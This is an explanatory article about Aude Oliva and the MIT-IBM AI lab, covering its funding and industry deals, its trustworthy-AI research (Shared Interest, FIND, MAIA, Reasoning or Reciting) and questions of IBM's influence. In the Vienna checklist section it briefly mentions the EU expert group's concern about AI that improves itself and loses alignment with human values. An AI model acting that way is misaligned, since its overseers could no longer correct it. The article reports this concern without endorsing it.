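# Aude Oliva, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and trustworthy AI

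## What does Aude Oliva do at MIT, and how does the lab with IBM work?

Aude Oliva is a cognitive scientist and computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how people and machines make sense of what they see. Since 2017 she has also helped run a lab that MIT shares with IBM. It was called the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab until April 2026, when it became the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. IBM supplies most of the money, and researchers from both institutions do the work. The lab's projects in artificial intelligence (AI) range from drug discovery to computer hardware. Its directors say one of its aims is trustworthy AI, meaning AI that people have good reason to rely on.

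Oliva studied psychology before moving into computing. According to her official biography, MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Aude Oliva*, she has a first degree in psychology with a minor in philosophy, master's degrees in experimental psychology and cognitive science, and a doctorate in cognitive science from the Institut National Polytechnique in Grenoble. She studies how people recognise a scene, where they look and why some pictures are memorable, using both brain scans and neural networks, the layered programs that learn from examples and underlie most current AI. She joined MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2004 and its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) in 2012, according to TEDxMIT's *Aude Oliva*. She is a senior research scientist at CSAIL and heads its Computational Perception and Cognition group, according to MIT-IBM Watson AI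 Lab's *Aude Oliva*.

### The posts, in order

In September 2017 MIT chose Antonio Torralba, a professor who works on computer vision, as the lab's "inaugural MIT director", according to MIT News' *New leadership for MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*. Oliva served as MIT executive director. TEDxMIT says she joined the lab's leadership in 2017.

In June 2018 she took a second executive directorship, at the MIT Quest for Intelligence, a campus-wide programme that MIT had launched that February to study human and machine intelligence and apply the results. Torralba directed the Quest too. According to MIT News' *MIT announces leadership of its Quest for Intelligence*, it had two halves: the Core, for the science and engineering of intelligence, and the Bridge, for getting the resulting tools to people in other disciplines.

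Oliva then succeeded Torralba as the lab's MIT director, probably in January 2020. MIT's 2018–2019 report on the Quest, which mentions events of September 2019, still lists Torralba in the post and Oliva as executive director. She signed the 2019–2020 report as the lab's MIT director. Between the two reports, in January 2020, the Quest became part of the new MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, and Torralba gave up the Quest directorship to head the faculty of AI and decision making.

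The same reshuffle made Oliva one of three co-directors of the Quest. Her job was to find practical problems on which its scientists and engineers could test their models. By the academic year 2020–2021, MIT had appointed one of the three, the neuroscientist James DiCarlo, as sole director. MIT School of Science's *James DiCarlo named director of the MIT Quest for Intelligence* gives Oliva's new role as director of MIT Quest Corporate, in charge of dealings with industry. MIT's report on the lab for that year uses the same title for her.

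That post seems to have lapsed. In 2025, MIT renamed the Quest the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence to mark a large gift from the Siegel Family Endowment. Its *Leadership* page still lists DiCarlo as director and Nicholas Roy, the third former co-director, as head of systems engineering. The page lists no corporate director and does not mention Oliva. The Quest says companies that want to join now write to a corporate engagement manager.

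In October 2021, Oliva became director of strategic industry engagement for the whole Schwarzman College of Computing. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Who we are* still lists that title in 2026, alongside her directorship of the lab.

### Money, directors and the choice of projects

IBM and MIT announced the lab on 7 September 2017, and IBM planned to invest $240 million over ten years. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *IBM and MIT to pursue joint research in artificial intelligence* described it as one of the largest long-term collaborations on AI between a university and a company. The money also pays for IBM's scientists, and MIT News put the share for MIT research at $90 million. MIT reported spending $9.4 million in the academic year 2020–2021, which fits that share.

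The lab has one director from MIT and one from IBM. IBM hired David Cox, then a Harvard professor, to direct its half in February 2018, according to Xconomy's *A Glimpse of A.I.’s Future*, and he has held the job since. Chairs from each institution sit above the two directors. In the early years, the chairs were Anantha Chandrakasan, then MIT's dean of engineering, and Dario Gil of IBM Research.

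Researchers compete for the lab's money by submitting proposals. Under the original plan, a committee with equal numbers of MIT faculty and IBM researchers, working under the two directors, chose which to fund. By 2021, experts from both sides reviewed each proposal and a steering committee with two members from each institution discussed them in an advisory role. The proposals were then ranked. So Oliva helps steer the portfolio, but by MIT's account the chairs made the final awards. By 2019 the lab had received 253 proposals and awarded 83 grants, or about one for every three proposals.

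Oliva has also done her own research under this arrangement. She and Dan Gutfreund of IBM trained models to recognise what is happening in short video clips, using Moments in Time, a collection of a million of them.

Other companies can pay to join the lab. The first four members joined in 2019: Samsung, the medical-device maker Boston Scientific, the construction-technology firm Nexplore and the financial-data provider Refinitiv. In Xconomy's *New Deals May Double $240M Funding For MIT-IBM AI Lab, Director Says*, Cox said he wanted "a relatively small number in deep, deep engagements", and that members' money might eventually double IBM's investment. Two years later, the seven members had added $30 million, an eighth of IBM's investment. In return, each member got one to five active research projects, software that IBM engineers tailored to its business, and introductions to MIT faculty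 and students. The members' aims were mostly operational. Woodside, an energy company, wanted something close to an autopilot for its liquefied-gas plants, and Evonik wanted to digitise its chemical research.

### What "industry engagement" means in practice

The phrase in Oliva's job title refers to a fairly concrete trade in which companies pay for research and the chance to follow it closely, and MIT gets money for projects, students and events. Since 2018, a large part of Oliva's work has been designing the packages, finding the companies and matching them with professors.

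Her slides from that year show the packages at an early stage. In *The Quest for Intelligence*, Oliva offered companies three tiers of membership: Discovery, Exploratory and Visionary. The lowest tier included exposure to "emerging trends, technologies and talent", the middle one added research, and the top one added a long-term research plan. MIT's 2019–2020 report on the Quest gives the prices.

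| Tier | Price | What the company received | Members in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | $275,000 a year for three years | MIT events, access to students, previews of research and tools | 8 |
| Exploratory | $1 million a year for three years | The same, plus research projects with Quest staff | 1 |
| Visionary | $5 million a year for five years | Joint projects, early results, and the option of placing its own researchers at MIT | 1 |

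At those prices, ten members brought in about $8.2 million a year, well over half of it from the insurer Liberty Mutual. Oliva was that collaboration's principal investigator, the person who answers to MIT for how a grant is run. In the first year, Liberty Mutual asked for proposals, received 23 and awarded seven grants worth $2 million in total. The subjects included the analysis of policy language and tools for keeping employees. The renamed Quest still sells three tiers, now called Discover, Explore and Catalyze, and companies in the top tier can still place their own experts inside the programme.

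The MIT-Amazon Science Hub, which opened on 4 October 2021, follows a similar pattern with a single sponsor. Amazon agreed to provide gifts and research funding over five years, The Robot Report noted. The money was for graduate and postdoctoral fellowships, open research symposia and projects led by MIT faculty. The hub was partly meant to create a recognisable path for gifts and sponsored research and make new projects easier to start, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *MIT and Amazon establish the Science Hub* (2021). Oliva was the first principal investigator and has since handed over the role. The college's *MIT-Amazon Science Hub* lists Sertac Karaman, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics, as faculty director and a member of an advisory committee of four people from MIT and four from Amazon.

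The lab with IBM holds a yearly open day. The April 2023 programme, listed in MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *MIT-IBM Industry Showcase*, began with a morning for members only and a separate briefing for companies that were thinking of joining. After lunch, Oliva and Cox presented the lab's research strategy, and guests toured the demonstrations. The two keynote talks were on trustworthy foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) and on generative AI and explainability. The lab thus chose to present work on trust to paying companies, which is relevant to the concern that funders shape what such labs study.

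### What the lab counts

For its first run, from 2017 to 2026, the lab has published totals in MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*:

- over 210 research projects, with more than 150 MIT faculty members and more than 200 IBM researchers
- over 1,500 peer-reviewed articles
- 61 patent disclosures
- 54 innovations that member companies put to use
- more than 500 students and postdoctoral researchers with funding from the lab

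These are large numbers for one collaboration, though the article count is uncertain. Elsewhere the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab gives a count of over 1,600, while in 2021, after four years, MIT counted about 130 papers that MIT and IBM researchers had written together. Yearly output may have risen about eightfold after that, but it seems more likely that much of the gap exists because the later total includes more kinds of papers, such as those by one side alone.

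A bigger problem is that such totals are weak evidence about trust. An article on explaining a model's decisions counts the same whether or not the explanations are accurate. A patent disclosure is an inventor's notice that something may deserve a patent, which is far less than a working product. The 54 innovations come closest to a measure of use, but a tool that a company relied on for years counts the same as one it tried for a month, and the total doesn't show whether any of them made a system safer or easier to check. The totals also can't show what the same professors would have published with other funding.

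In its annual report for 2023–2024, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab (2025) reported more than 90,000 citations and an h-index above 130, and concluded that its impact "speaks for itself". (An h-index of 130 means that 130 papers have at least 130 citations each.) Those figures show that other researchers read and use the work. Finding out whether the work gives anyone better grounds for relying on an AI system requires looking at particular projects.

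### The change of April 2026

According to Sazinsky (2026), in *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*, MIT and IBM announced the lab's new name and wider remit on 29 April 2026. The main addition is quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small systems to tackle certain problems that are beyond ordinary computers. The lab's 2017 founding plan already included work at the intersection of quantum computing and machine learning, but Cox recalled in IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT* that the early quantum projects were few and "mostly theoretical".

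The lab now has three areas, each with one lead from MIT and one from IBM. The text of the joint announcement, which MIT Physics published under the same title, names them:

| Area | MIT lead | IBM lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Jacob Andreas | Kenney Ng |
| Algorithms | Vinod Vaikuntanathan | Vasileios Kalantzis |
| Quantum | Aram Harrow | Hanhee Paik |

Oliva and Cox stay on as co-directors. Chandrakasan, now MIT's provost, remains MIT chair, with Dan Huttenlocher, dean of the Schwarzman College, as co-chair. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, is the chair for IBM. Chandrakasan spoke of "another decade of impact", but the partners did not announce a new figure to follow the $240 million.

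AI is therefore now one of the lab's three subjects rather than its only one. In AI, the partners plan to work on small, efficient language models and on business systems for settings "where reliability, transparency, and trust are essential".

### The terms

Words like these are easy to confuse in announcements, but researchers use more exact terms. Suppose a hospital has a neural network that flags chest X-rays for a doctor to review.

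*Explainable AI* means methods that give a person reasons for a system's particular output, such as why a network flagged a patient's X-ray. *Interpretability* is the study of what the internal parts of a trained network represent and do. A researcher might look at a single unit (one artificial neuron or channel) and ask whether it responds to a shadow on the lung or to the label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays.

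*Robustness* is a system's ability to keep working correctly when its inputs are unusual or have been deliberately altered. The X-ray network would need to work on images from a different make of scanner and on images doctored to fool it. *Trustworthy AI* is the broadest of these terms. Institutions usually define it as a list of requirements, such as transparency, robustness, fairness and human oversight, and a system can meet one while failing another. For example, the X-ray network might work on every scanner but give the doctor no usable reason for any of its flags, or give a fluent reason that has little to do with how it reached its result.

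## What did the lab and the Quest promise on trustworthy AI, and what did they produce?

IBM and MIT organised the lab around four "pillars" when they set it up in 2017, and none was specifically about trust. The pillars were algorithms, the physics of AI (including new hardware), industrial uses, and what MIT ILP, the university's liaison office for companies, called "advancing shared prosperity through AI", which covered uses of AI for social good. Explainable AI was one topic among the first projects, which Cox described in Xconomy's *Chasing A.I. Breakthroughs* as including new explainability tools, brain-inspired algorithms, health care and quantum computing.

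On 20 November 2018, the Quest and CSAIL held a symposium to explore "the latest techniques for making AI more trustworthy", according to MIT CSAIL's *Quest Symposium on Robust, Interpretable AI*. Torralba hosted it with Aleksander Madry, an MIT computer scientist who works on robustness. Six professors spoke and 40 students presented posters.

Madry explained in MIT News' *3Q* that researchers had spent years getting systems to perform acceptably on average and now had to improve the worst case. Luca Daniel was developing a way to measure a network's resilience. Tommi Jaakkola showed how to train a network to behave like a simple linear formula near any one input, which makes each prediction easier to explain. David Sontag described a large public collection of chest X-rays in which a sceptical radiologist had found widespread labelling errors. That example usefully qualifies the rest of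 the programme, since making a network robust does not correct the errors it learns from wrong labels. Madry said all the talks showed that guarantees involve trade-offs.

Oliva was an executive director of the Quest by then, but she is not among the speakers MIT News describes. The symposium showcased research already under way at MIT, so it is better evidence of the Quest's priorities than of its output.

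### From explanation to reliability

The lab later described its goal as "Broad AI", a stage between systems that do one task and the fully autonomous machines of science fiction. Broad AI would combine several kinds of data, learn more efficiently and move between tasks, according to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. That definition doesn't require people to be able to follow what the system does. The lab's website did have a page on explainability. The lab's *2021-2022 Annual Report* (2022) included robustness among its project keywords, and its *2022-2023 Annual Report* (2023) listed algorithmic fairness as one of the fields the lab combined with AI.

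By the time of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2025), the emphasis had moved. Cox and Oliva's joint introduction mentions "fairness, reliability, efficiency, and trustworthiness", and the report includes "explainable algorithms" among the lab's research targets. But none of the eleven projects it showcases is mainly about explaining a network's decisions. The three that deal most directly with trust are about when to rely on a system. Daniel's project builds physical laws into networks that make forecasts. Another estimates how uncertain a large model's answers are. The third, which Sontag helps lead, teaches people when to use an AI assistant's suggestion and when to ignore it.

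In 2026 the lab no longer names explainability as a theme. It isn't one of the lab's three areas, and neither MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *AI, algorithms, and quantum for real-world impact* nor its *Inside the lab* mentions it. The joint announcement that Sazinsky reported describes transparency and trust as requirements for business systems. The old page, MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Explainability*, was still online in June 2026, but its newest entry seems to date from early 2025.

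Work on trust has continued under other names. Recent headlines in the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *News* concern overconfident language models and unreliable rankings of chatbots. The lab began with tools for explaining AI, but its director, Cox, is now content, at least in one case, with a check that works. Describing software functions that check whether a model's answer is made up, he told IBM Research, "The user doesn't need to know how that function worked." He was making an ordinary point about programming, where hiding the details is good practice.

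### Comparing a model's evidence with a person's

The explainability page lists 19 items, mostly news stories about research papers. Oliva co-wrote none of the studies discussed below.

A network that correctly labels a photograph "electric locomotive" may have recognised the engine or relied on the railway tracks. Saliency methods are meant to distinguish these cases by scoring how important each part of an input is to the output, usually as a heatmap. People have to inspect the heatmaps one at a time, and in practice they look at a few and may pick the ones that suit them. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of this inspection with quantitative measures. Two of the four authors worked at MIT and two at IBM Research, and the lab lists the study as its own.

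The method needs two sets of pixels: those a person marked as the object, and those the saliency method marked as important. Say the person's box holds 100 pixels, the saliency method picks out 50, and 40 of these fall inside the box. Shared Interest calculates three scores:

| Score | Calculation | Result | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth coverage | shared pixels ÷ the person's pixels | 40/100 = 0.40 | The model used most of the object |
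| Saliency coverage | shared pixels ÷ the model's pixels | 40/50 = 0.80 | The model used little except the object |
| Intersection over union | shared pixels ÷ all pixels marked by either | 40/110 = 0.36 | The two sets nearly match |

Combining these scores with whether the model was right gives eight recurring patterns. A correct answer with high saliency coverage and low ground truth coverage often means that part of the object, such as a dog's face, was enough to identify it. A correct answer with scores near zero is more worrying, because the model probably relied on the background. Freethink's *How to tell if you can trust an AI* gives the examples of a snowmobile and a streetcar that the model identified correctly using almost entirely the wrong pixels. An analyst can sort thousands of images by these scores and check the suspicious ones first.

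The researchers tried the method with a dermatologist, who examined a skin-cancer classifier, and with a machine-learning researcher. Both found reasons to question a model more quickly than they could by hand. These case studies did not measure whether anyone went on to make better decisions. Other researchers have questioned whether saliency maps faithfully show what a network is doing, which Boggust and colleagues set aside as a separate problem. If the map is wrong, the scores are wrong. Even a perfect map shows only where the evidence was, so a network could rely on the right patch of skin and still classify it wrongly.

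### Getting one model to explain another

Shared Interest also needs people to mark up the images, which takes them a lot of work when the model is large. An obvious next step is to have an AI system explain the model, but someone then has to check its explanations, and nobody has a correct explanation of a real network to compare them with.

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) got round this by building over 2,000 small functions whose behaviour they already knew. Some do arithmetic or rearrange letters, while others respond to a concept or look up facts. A number of them contain a planted irregularity. For example, one gives the capital of any country except those in South America. The explainer is a language model that can't see inside the function. It chooses inputs, looks at the outputs, forms a hypothesis and tests it.

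In one run, GPT-4 tried a few random words and got a high score only for "car". It then tried other vehicles, found that "bus" scored high and "boat" close to zero, and concluded that the function detected ground transport. The true answer was road transport, so this was a good result with a small error in it. ("Train" had scored just 0.13.)

Even GPT-4, the best explainer, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It wrote code that correctly reproduced 33% of the numerical functions. Giving it some well-chosen examples at the start raised its success rate on concept functions from 56% to 89%, which suggests that it had often been testing the wrong inputs. It also tended to miss small irregular regions. This is a serious weakness in an auditing tool, because a hidden bias may well affect only a small group of cases. These results date from 2023, and current models are much stronger.

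The same group then built MAIA, an agent that runs experiments on vision networks. It collects the images that activate a unit most strongly, proposes what they have in common, and generates or edits pictures to test that hypothesis. For one unit, the possible explanations were facial expressions, chins and neckties. When MAIA added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the unit's response rose. MAIA also found that one classifier was likely to mislabel black Labradors, which suggested a bias towards yellow ones.

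MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* reports that MAIA's descriptions were often as good as those of human experts, but that MAIA sometimes incorrectly confirmed its first guess or drew conclusions from too little evidence.

The lab and several other funders helped pay for FIND and MAIA, and other work has since built on them. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's programming interface for an agent that looks for the visual features a model depends on. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts, with instructions to conclude after 25 rounds. This reuse is better evidence of usefulness than a citation count, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct.

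### Judging reliability without an explanation

Two more studies on the explainability page are about how far to rely on a system whose workings stay hidden, and don't explain anything in the sense used here.

The more recent work is about general-purpose models that turn an input into an embedding, a long list of numbers that other programs use for their own tasks. In *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023) wanted to judge an embedding's reliability before anyone has chosen those tasks. They define reliability as average performance on an input across many tasks. The lab's part is clear from one author's affiliation, "MIT-IBM Lab & Red Hat AI", and from the 2023–2024 annual report, which names him and an MIT co-author as leaders of a related project.

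The usual way to measure uncertainty is to train several models and see whether they agree. This fails with embeddings because two models can arrange the same images in the same pattern, but rotated, so that all the numbers differ even though both models are equally useful. Park and colleagues instead compare the test image's neighbours. They find the 100 reference images nearest to it in each model and measure how much the lists overlap. If one model puts a picture of a fox next to dogs and another puts it next to cats, the overlap is small and the embedding may be unreliable.

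They also prove why a stable neighbour helps. Suppose every model places the test image within a distance ε of the same reference image. Then the variance of the later predictions for the test image is at most

(√2 · L · ε + σ)²

Here L limits how sharply a prediction can change as the embedding changes, and σ is the spread of the models' predictions for the reference image. If the reference image is a close neighbour of the test image (small ε) and the models agree on it (small σ), they must nearly agree on the test image too, though they may still be wrong.

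The experiments show the same gap. Park and colleagues trained ten networks in each of twelve settings and compared the overlap score with actual performance, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. In all twelve, the score correlated more strongly with how decisive the later predictions were than with their accuracy, for which the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. Ignoring ties, this means the score picks the more reliable of two random images about 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Rival methods usually had lower correlations, sometimes negative ones, though a few beat the score in particular settings.

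An extended version of the paper, which cites work from 2026, makes the method far more practical by removing the need to train ten models. Instead, it makes small random changes to a single model's parameters and checks whether the neighbours stay the same. The paper mentions GPT-5 as motivation, but the experiments use fairly small image networks and standard datasets of small images, so how well the method would work on a frontier language model is an open question.

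The lab and the Quest both funded *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether language models had learned general skills or just the familiar versions of tasks. The researchers changed a rule in each of 11 tasks, asking models to add in base 9, for instance, or to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. They also asked a simpler question to check that the model had understood the new rule.

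GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 all did consistently worse on the altered tasks than on the normal ones. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Giving the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap on addition problems but didn't close it. But the models usually did better than chance, and those that did well on the normal tasks tended to do better on the altered ones, so the researchers concluded that reasoning and memorisation coexist. They also said that some altered tasks may just be harder.

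The lab's page still lists this study under the headline "Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated". The headline's present tense is out of date, since the experiments tested models from early 2023 and provide little evidence about those of 2026. But a high score on a familiar test still may not carry over to an unfamiliar one, as the study warned.

### Does IBM's money shape the research?

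IBM sells AI to businesses, and it also helps choose which research on trustworthy AI gets done. This is a concern even if no one falsifies results, because a company can influence a field just by choosing which questions to fund.

There is some reason to take this seriously. The 2023–2024 annual report states that a "significant portion" of the lab's projects led to improvements in IBM's Granite models and watsonx products. Cox told IBM Research that the resources AI research requires were already making the field "increasingly industry-dominated" when he was a professor, and that the situation has since become "a million times worse". A professor who needs those resources has a motive to propose projects that a company will like.

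None of the studies described above reports a failure in an IBM product. Wu and colleagues found fault with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and FIND tested models from OpenAI and Meta. The choice of models is also suggestive, though it has a good innocent explanation, since these were among the leading models of 2023 and any independent researcher would probably have picked them. But a customer would learn very little from this work about whether to trust Granite.

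The lab's defenders can point first to its openness. Under the 2017 plan, which MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences published, the lab's scientists were to publish their work, help release open-source material and encourage ethical uses of AI. The plan also aimed to get MIT faculty and students to start companies. The studies discussed here kept at least the promise to publish. The Shared Interest and FIND papers and their code are public, so outsiders can check them. Schwettmann and colleagues also state that their funders "had no role" in the experiments, the analysis or the decision to publish. This addresses the fear of doctored results fairly well, but not the choice of topics, because someone has already decided to fund the project by the time researchers design an experiment.

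The defence on that point is that MIT and IBM choose projects jointly. Leaders from both institutions approved 49 of the first 186 proposals, according to Xconomy. MIT therefore had a real say, but so did IBM, and a project that would embarrass the company needed approval from its own employees. The rejected proposals would be the best evidence. If the lab turned down audits of IBM's own systems, the objection would be strong. If nobody proposed any, the problem would start earlier, with what professors think is worth proposing.

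In 2026, Cox credited the arrangement's success to IBM's decision to put its own researchers next to the campus and to a ten-year commitment that gave people time to get to know one another. "If you just throw money over the wall, it's not going to work," he told IBM Research. He added that IBM can show professors problems they hadn't considered, and that the answers are often of general scientific interest.

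This is plausible, and a ten-year commitment should protect slow research better than a series of one-year contracts. But the objection was about the lab's independence, not its productivity. The more closely professors work with the company, the more readily they will come to share its view of which problems matter. The lab's move from explaining decisions to measuring reliability may be an example, since it suits a company with products to sell. But one would also expect that move after language models changed the whole field, and the lab's record alone can't show which cause had more effect.

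## What has Oliva said about understanding and trusting AI?

Oliva has said far less publicly about trust than the lab has. The record consists of two sets of slides, a handful of quoted sentences and some event notices. The slides, which she made as executive director of the Quest, contain the most material. They show her points but not how she argued for them.

On a 2018 slide, Oliva defined "trustworthy and robust AI" as systems whose decisions are "transparent, interpretable and explainable". Most neural networks of the time would have failed this demanding standard, however accurate they were, because nobody could follow the reasons for their answers. The definition leaves out robustness, even though the word is in the slide's title.

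By the following spring, Oliva had separated the two ideas. MIT ILP dates her talk at its Vienna conference to 3 April 2019. In her 2019 slides, she put the old definition, word for word, under the heading "Interpretable AI", and illustrated it with the same video, in which a network mistook brushing for washing dishes. A separate slide defined "Robust AI" as systems "immune to" adversarial attacks, such as doctored images. "Immune" is too strong, because the goal on that slide is "certified robustness evaluation", the kind of work Luca Daniel was doing at MIT, and such a certificate normally covers only alterations up to a stated size.

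Trust was a fairly small part of both talks. Under "current issues and challenges", Oliva listed a lack of accessibility, resources, expertise and reproducibility. Only reproducibility has much to do with whether to believe a system's results.

### The Vienna checklist

The 2019 slides also include a list for putting trustworthy AI into practice, which the 2018 slides lack. It consists of bare headings, such as "accountability" and "auditability of AI". Most of them match a document that had appeared less than four months earlier, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). The European Commission had set up this group of 52 people from universities, companies and campaigning organisations, including one from IBM. Their draft explains what the headings mean. For the developer of the hospital's X-ray network, the main ones would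 involve roughly this:

- **Accountability:** decide who answers for a mistake and how to put it right. Money may be enough when a system wrongly refuses a medical claim, but a victim of discrimination may also need an explanation and an apology.
- **Data governance:** look for bias in the scans and keep a record of what the network learned from. One patient's scans must not appear in both the training set and the test set, or the test will flatter the network.
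- **Human oversight:** test the system more, and govern it more strictly, the more it does on its own. The doctor must be free to overrule it.
- **Non-discrimination:** check whether the data leave out some groups of patients, and keep checking once the hospital is using the network.
- **Traceability:** document the system's decisions and the process that led to them.
- **Auditability:** make it possible for others to check the data, the algorithms and the design.
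- **Stated limits:** tell the hospital what the network can't do, so that it has realistic expectations.
- **Tracing a decision to its inputs:** for any one flag, be able to work back to the data and any ready-made models behind it.

A developer could do most of what is on the list with good records and honest communication, without knowing why the network reached a particular result. The expert group made the same distinction, saying that traceability can show how a decision came about but not always why. The list is therefore broader than Oliva's 2018 definition and mostly easier to satisfy.

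Explanation is the hardest item on the list. In 2019, a developer could have met nearly all the others for a neural network but would have struggled to meet this one. The group wrote that a trustworthy system is one whose behaviour people can understand, and admitted that this was "still an open challenge" for neural networks. It gave the example of small changes to an input that make a network confuse a school bus with an ostrich.

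### Is the list Oliva's own?

Mostly not, as a comparison with the draft makes clear.

| Oliva's slide, 2019 | Expert group's draft, December 2018 |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Same |
| Data governance | Same |
| Design for all, including vulnerable people | Design for all, with separate advice on vulnerable groups |
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight) | Same |
| Non-discrimination | Same |
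| Robustness, safety, transparency | Same, as three requirements |
| Respect for human autonomy and privacy | Same, as two requirements |
| Care | Not among the ten requirements |
| Traceability | Same |
| Define capabilities, limits and realistic expectations | Inform people of capabilities and limits so that they can set realistic expectations |
| Define the scope of transparency, use and misuse | Warning that transparency can open the door to misuse |
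| Communicate and document trade-offs | Same |
| Auditability, with specific measures for critical situations | Auditability, particularly in critical situations |
| Define how the system explains its decision | Define explanation methods |
| Visualisation of internal decisions | Not in the key guidance |
| Trace individual decisions to inputs and outputs | Trace individual decisions to inputs |

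This is too close to be a coincidence. The slide's first five items even follow the group's order, which was alphabetical to stress that all ten requirements were equally important. The slide's text doesn't credit the group, though Oliva may have named it aloud. Either way, the list summarizes other people's work, and it would be a mistake to quote it as her theory of trust. It does show that she thought the European approach worth presenting to an industry audience.

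The two additions, "care" and "visualisation of internal decisions", may be hers. "Care" is too vague to say much about. The second is more interesting because it fits her research. She co-wrote Network Dissection, which labels a network's units with visual concepts.

Her slide also leaves a lot out. For the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, technical reliability was half of trustworthy AI, and the other half was "ethical purpose", which meant respecting fundamental rights, the law and core values. Oliva took her items almost entirely from the chapter on putting the requirements into practice. She left out that chapter's advice on diverse teams, staff training and consulting the people a system affects, as well as the group's list of critical concerns, which included covert AI systems, mass scoring of citizens and autonomous weapons. The most speculative entry on that list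 was AI that improves itself and may lose its alignment with human values, and the group's members could not agree on how worrying it was. A one-slide summary of a document of about thirty pages has to omit most of it, so these gaps don't show that Oliva disagreed.

The list was out of date five days after the Vienna talk. The final guidelines came out on 8 April 2019, after more than 500 comments on the draft, according to TALP (2019), a research centre in Barcelona. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that they had seven requirements. The experts had combined some of the original ten, such as robustness with safety, and privacy with data governance.

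### Stages and forecasts

Both sets of slides divide the development of AI into three stages. Narrow AI does one task by finding patterns in large amounts of data. Emerging AI, which Oliva said the field was then entering, handles several tasks and applies what it learns from one to another. Human-level AI, for which she gave no date, has common sense, intuition, an "ethical overlay" and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want).

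She did not define "ethical overlay". The other items in that stage are abilities of the system, so the phrase probably means the system can make its own ethical judgements. If it instead means rules that developers add to a finished system, it conflicts with the Vienna checklist, which calls for ethical requirements from the early design phase. The expert group thought machines that make their own moral judgements were probably a very long way off.

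Oliva did put dates on one part of this, visual common sense. The 2018 milestones were recognition, abstraction, common sense, and a grasp of intention and causality, with theory of mind added in one version. The latest date was 2028, ten years away. In 2019 the latest date was 2024, five years away, but the targets had become easier. The goal was now "common sense-like" reasoning, the last milestone was "causality & intention-like", and theory of mind had been dropped. The suffix "-like" matters because a system can act as if it had common sense without reasoning as a person does.

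The less ambitious version has held up well. When Oliva made these slides, her team was training models to identify what was happening in three-second clips. *Could AI tell you where you left your keys?* (Zewe, June 2026) describes an MIT system that lets a robot remember detailed descriptions and exact locations of the objects it passes, which could help it answer questions in ordinary language. General-purpose models can now also watch a video and give a sensible account of what someone in it is trying to do, which looks very much like "intention-like" recognition.

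Progress on theory of mind is harder to judge, and the 2018 forecast still has two years to run. Language models can answer many questions about what a character in a story wrongly believes. A sceptic can object that their training data included thousands of such stories, and the altered tasks that Wu and colleagues devised show why that objection is worth testing. Oliva named no test for any of her milestones, so people can argue almost indefinitely about whether systems have reached them.

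She made a broader forecast in a leaflet for her research group, MIT CSAIL's *Computational Perception & Cognition*, which dates from late 2019 or after. She said that milestones in computer science that used to take six years now took six months, so people would see "several technological revolutions in a single decade". She didn't say which milestones she was counting, so the twelvefold speed-up is best read as an impression of where AI was heading, and a good one.

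### What brains and networks can teach each other

The same leaflet lists tools "to explain AI models" among the group's activities, alongside work on how the human brain recognises objects. Oliva has treated these as related problems for years. In *Dissecting artificial intelligence to better understand the human brain*, a Cognitive Neuroscience Society release published by Medical Xpress in March 2018, she said that neuroscientists have neurons and computer scientists have units, and that "we are doing experiments to try to determine what those components calculate."

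One such experiment used a network that Oliva and colleagues had trained on more than 10 million images to recognise 350 kinds of place, such as kitchens and parks. They expected it to learn about objects that go with a place, such as beds in bedrooms. It also unexpectedly learned to recognise people and animals, including dogs in parks and cats in living rooms.

The release's writer, not Oliva, called such a model "entirely transparent". This is true in the limited sense that a researcher can read every number in a network, which nobody can do with a living brain. Oliva called networks "mini-brains that can be studied, changed, evaluated". But access to the numbers is very different from the transparent decisions on her 2018 slide, and the dogs and cats came as a surprise even though the numbers could be read.

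She has also argued that ideas should flow the other way, from the study of the brain to AI. In *Incorporating Insights from Cognitive Science into AI*, an undated abstract from her time as executive director, Oliva promised to describe models closer to how people take in scenes, direct their attention and remember what matters. At a Stanford conference in October 2020, she said there was "a lot of 'gold' in basic neuroscience knowledge" for AI models, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Her team was combining magnetic and blood-flow brain scans to find out which regions respond to sights and sounds, and when. "We are learning the many common principles between human and AI cognition," she said.

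Two months later she joined an online Columbia University panel on the reverse question, *What Can Artificial Intelligence Teach Us About the Brain?* (2020). The event page lists the speakers but not their remarks.

There is a strong case for using networks to study brains, since a scientist can alter a network at will and run it again. It is less clear how much AI has gained in return. At the lab's open day, apparently the one in April 2023, Oliva said that "quite a bit of good ideas from neuroscience and cognitive science" were making their way into the lab's research, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Creating space for the evolution of generative and trustworthy AI*. Cox also said there that bigger models and more computing power were driving innovation, but that smaller models with better data sometimes beat larger ones. Both can be right, but Cox's explanation probably accounts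 for more of the progress since 2020.

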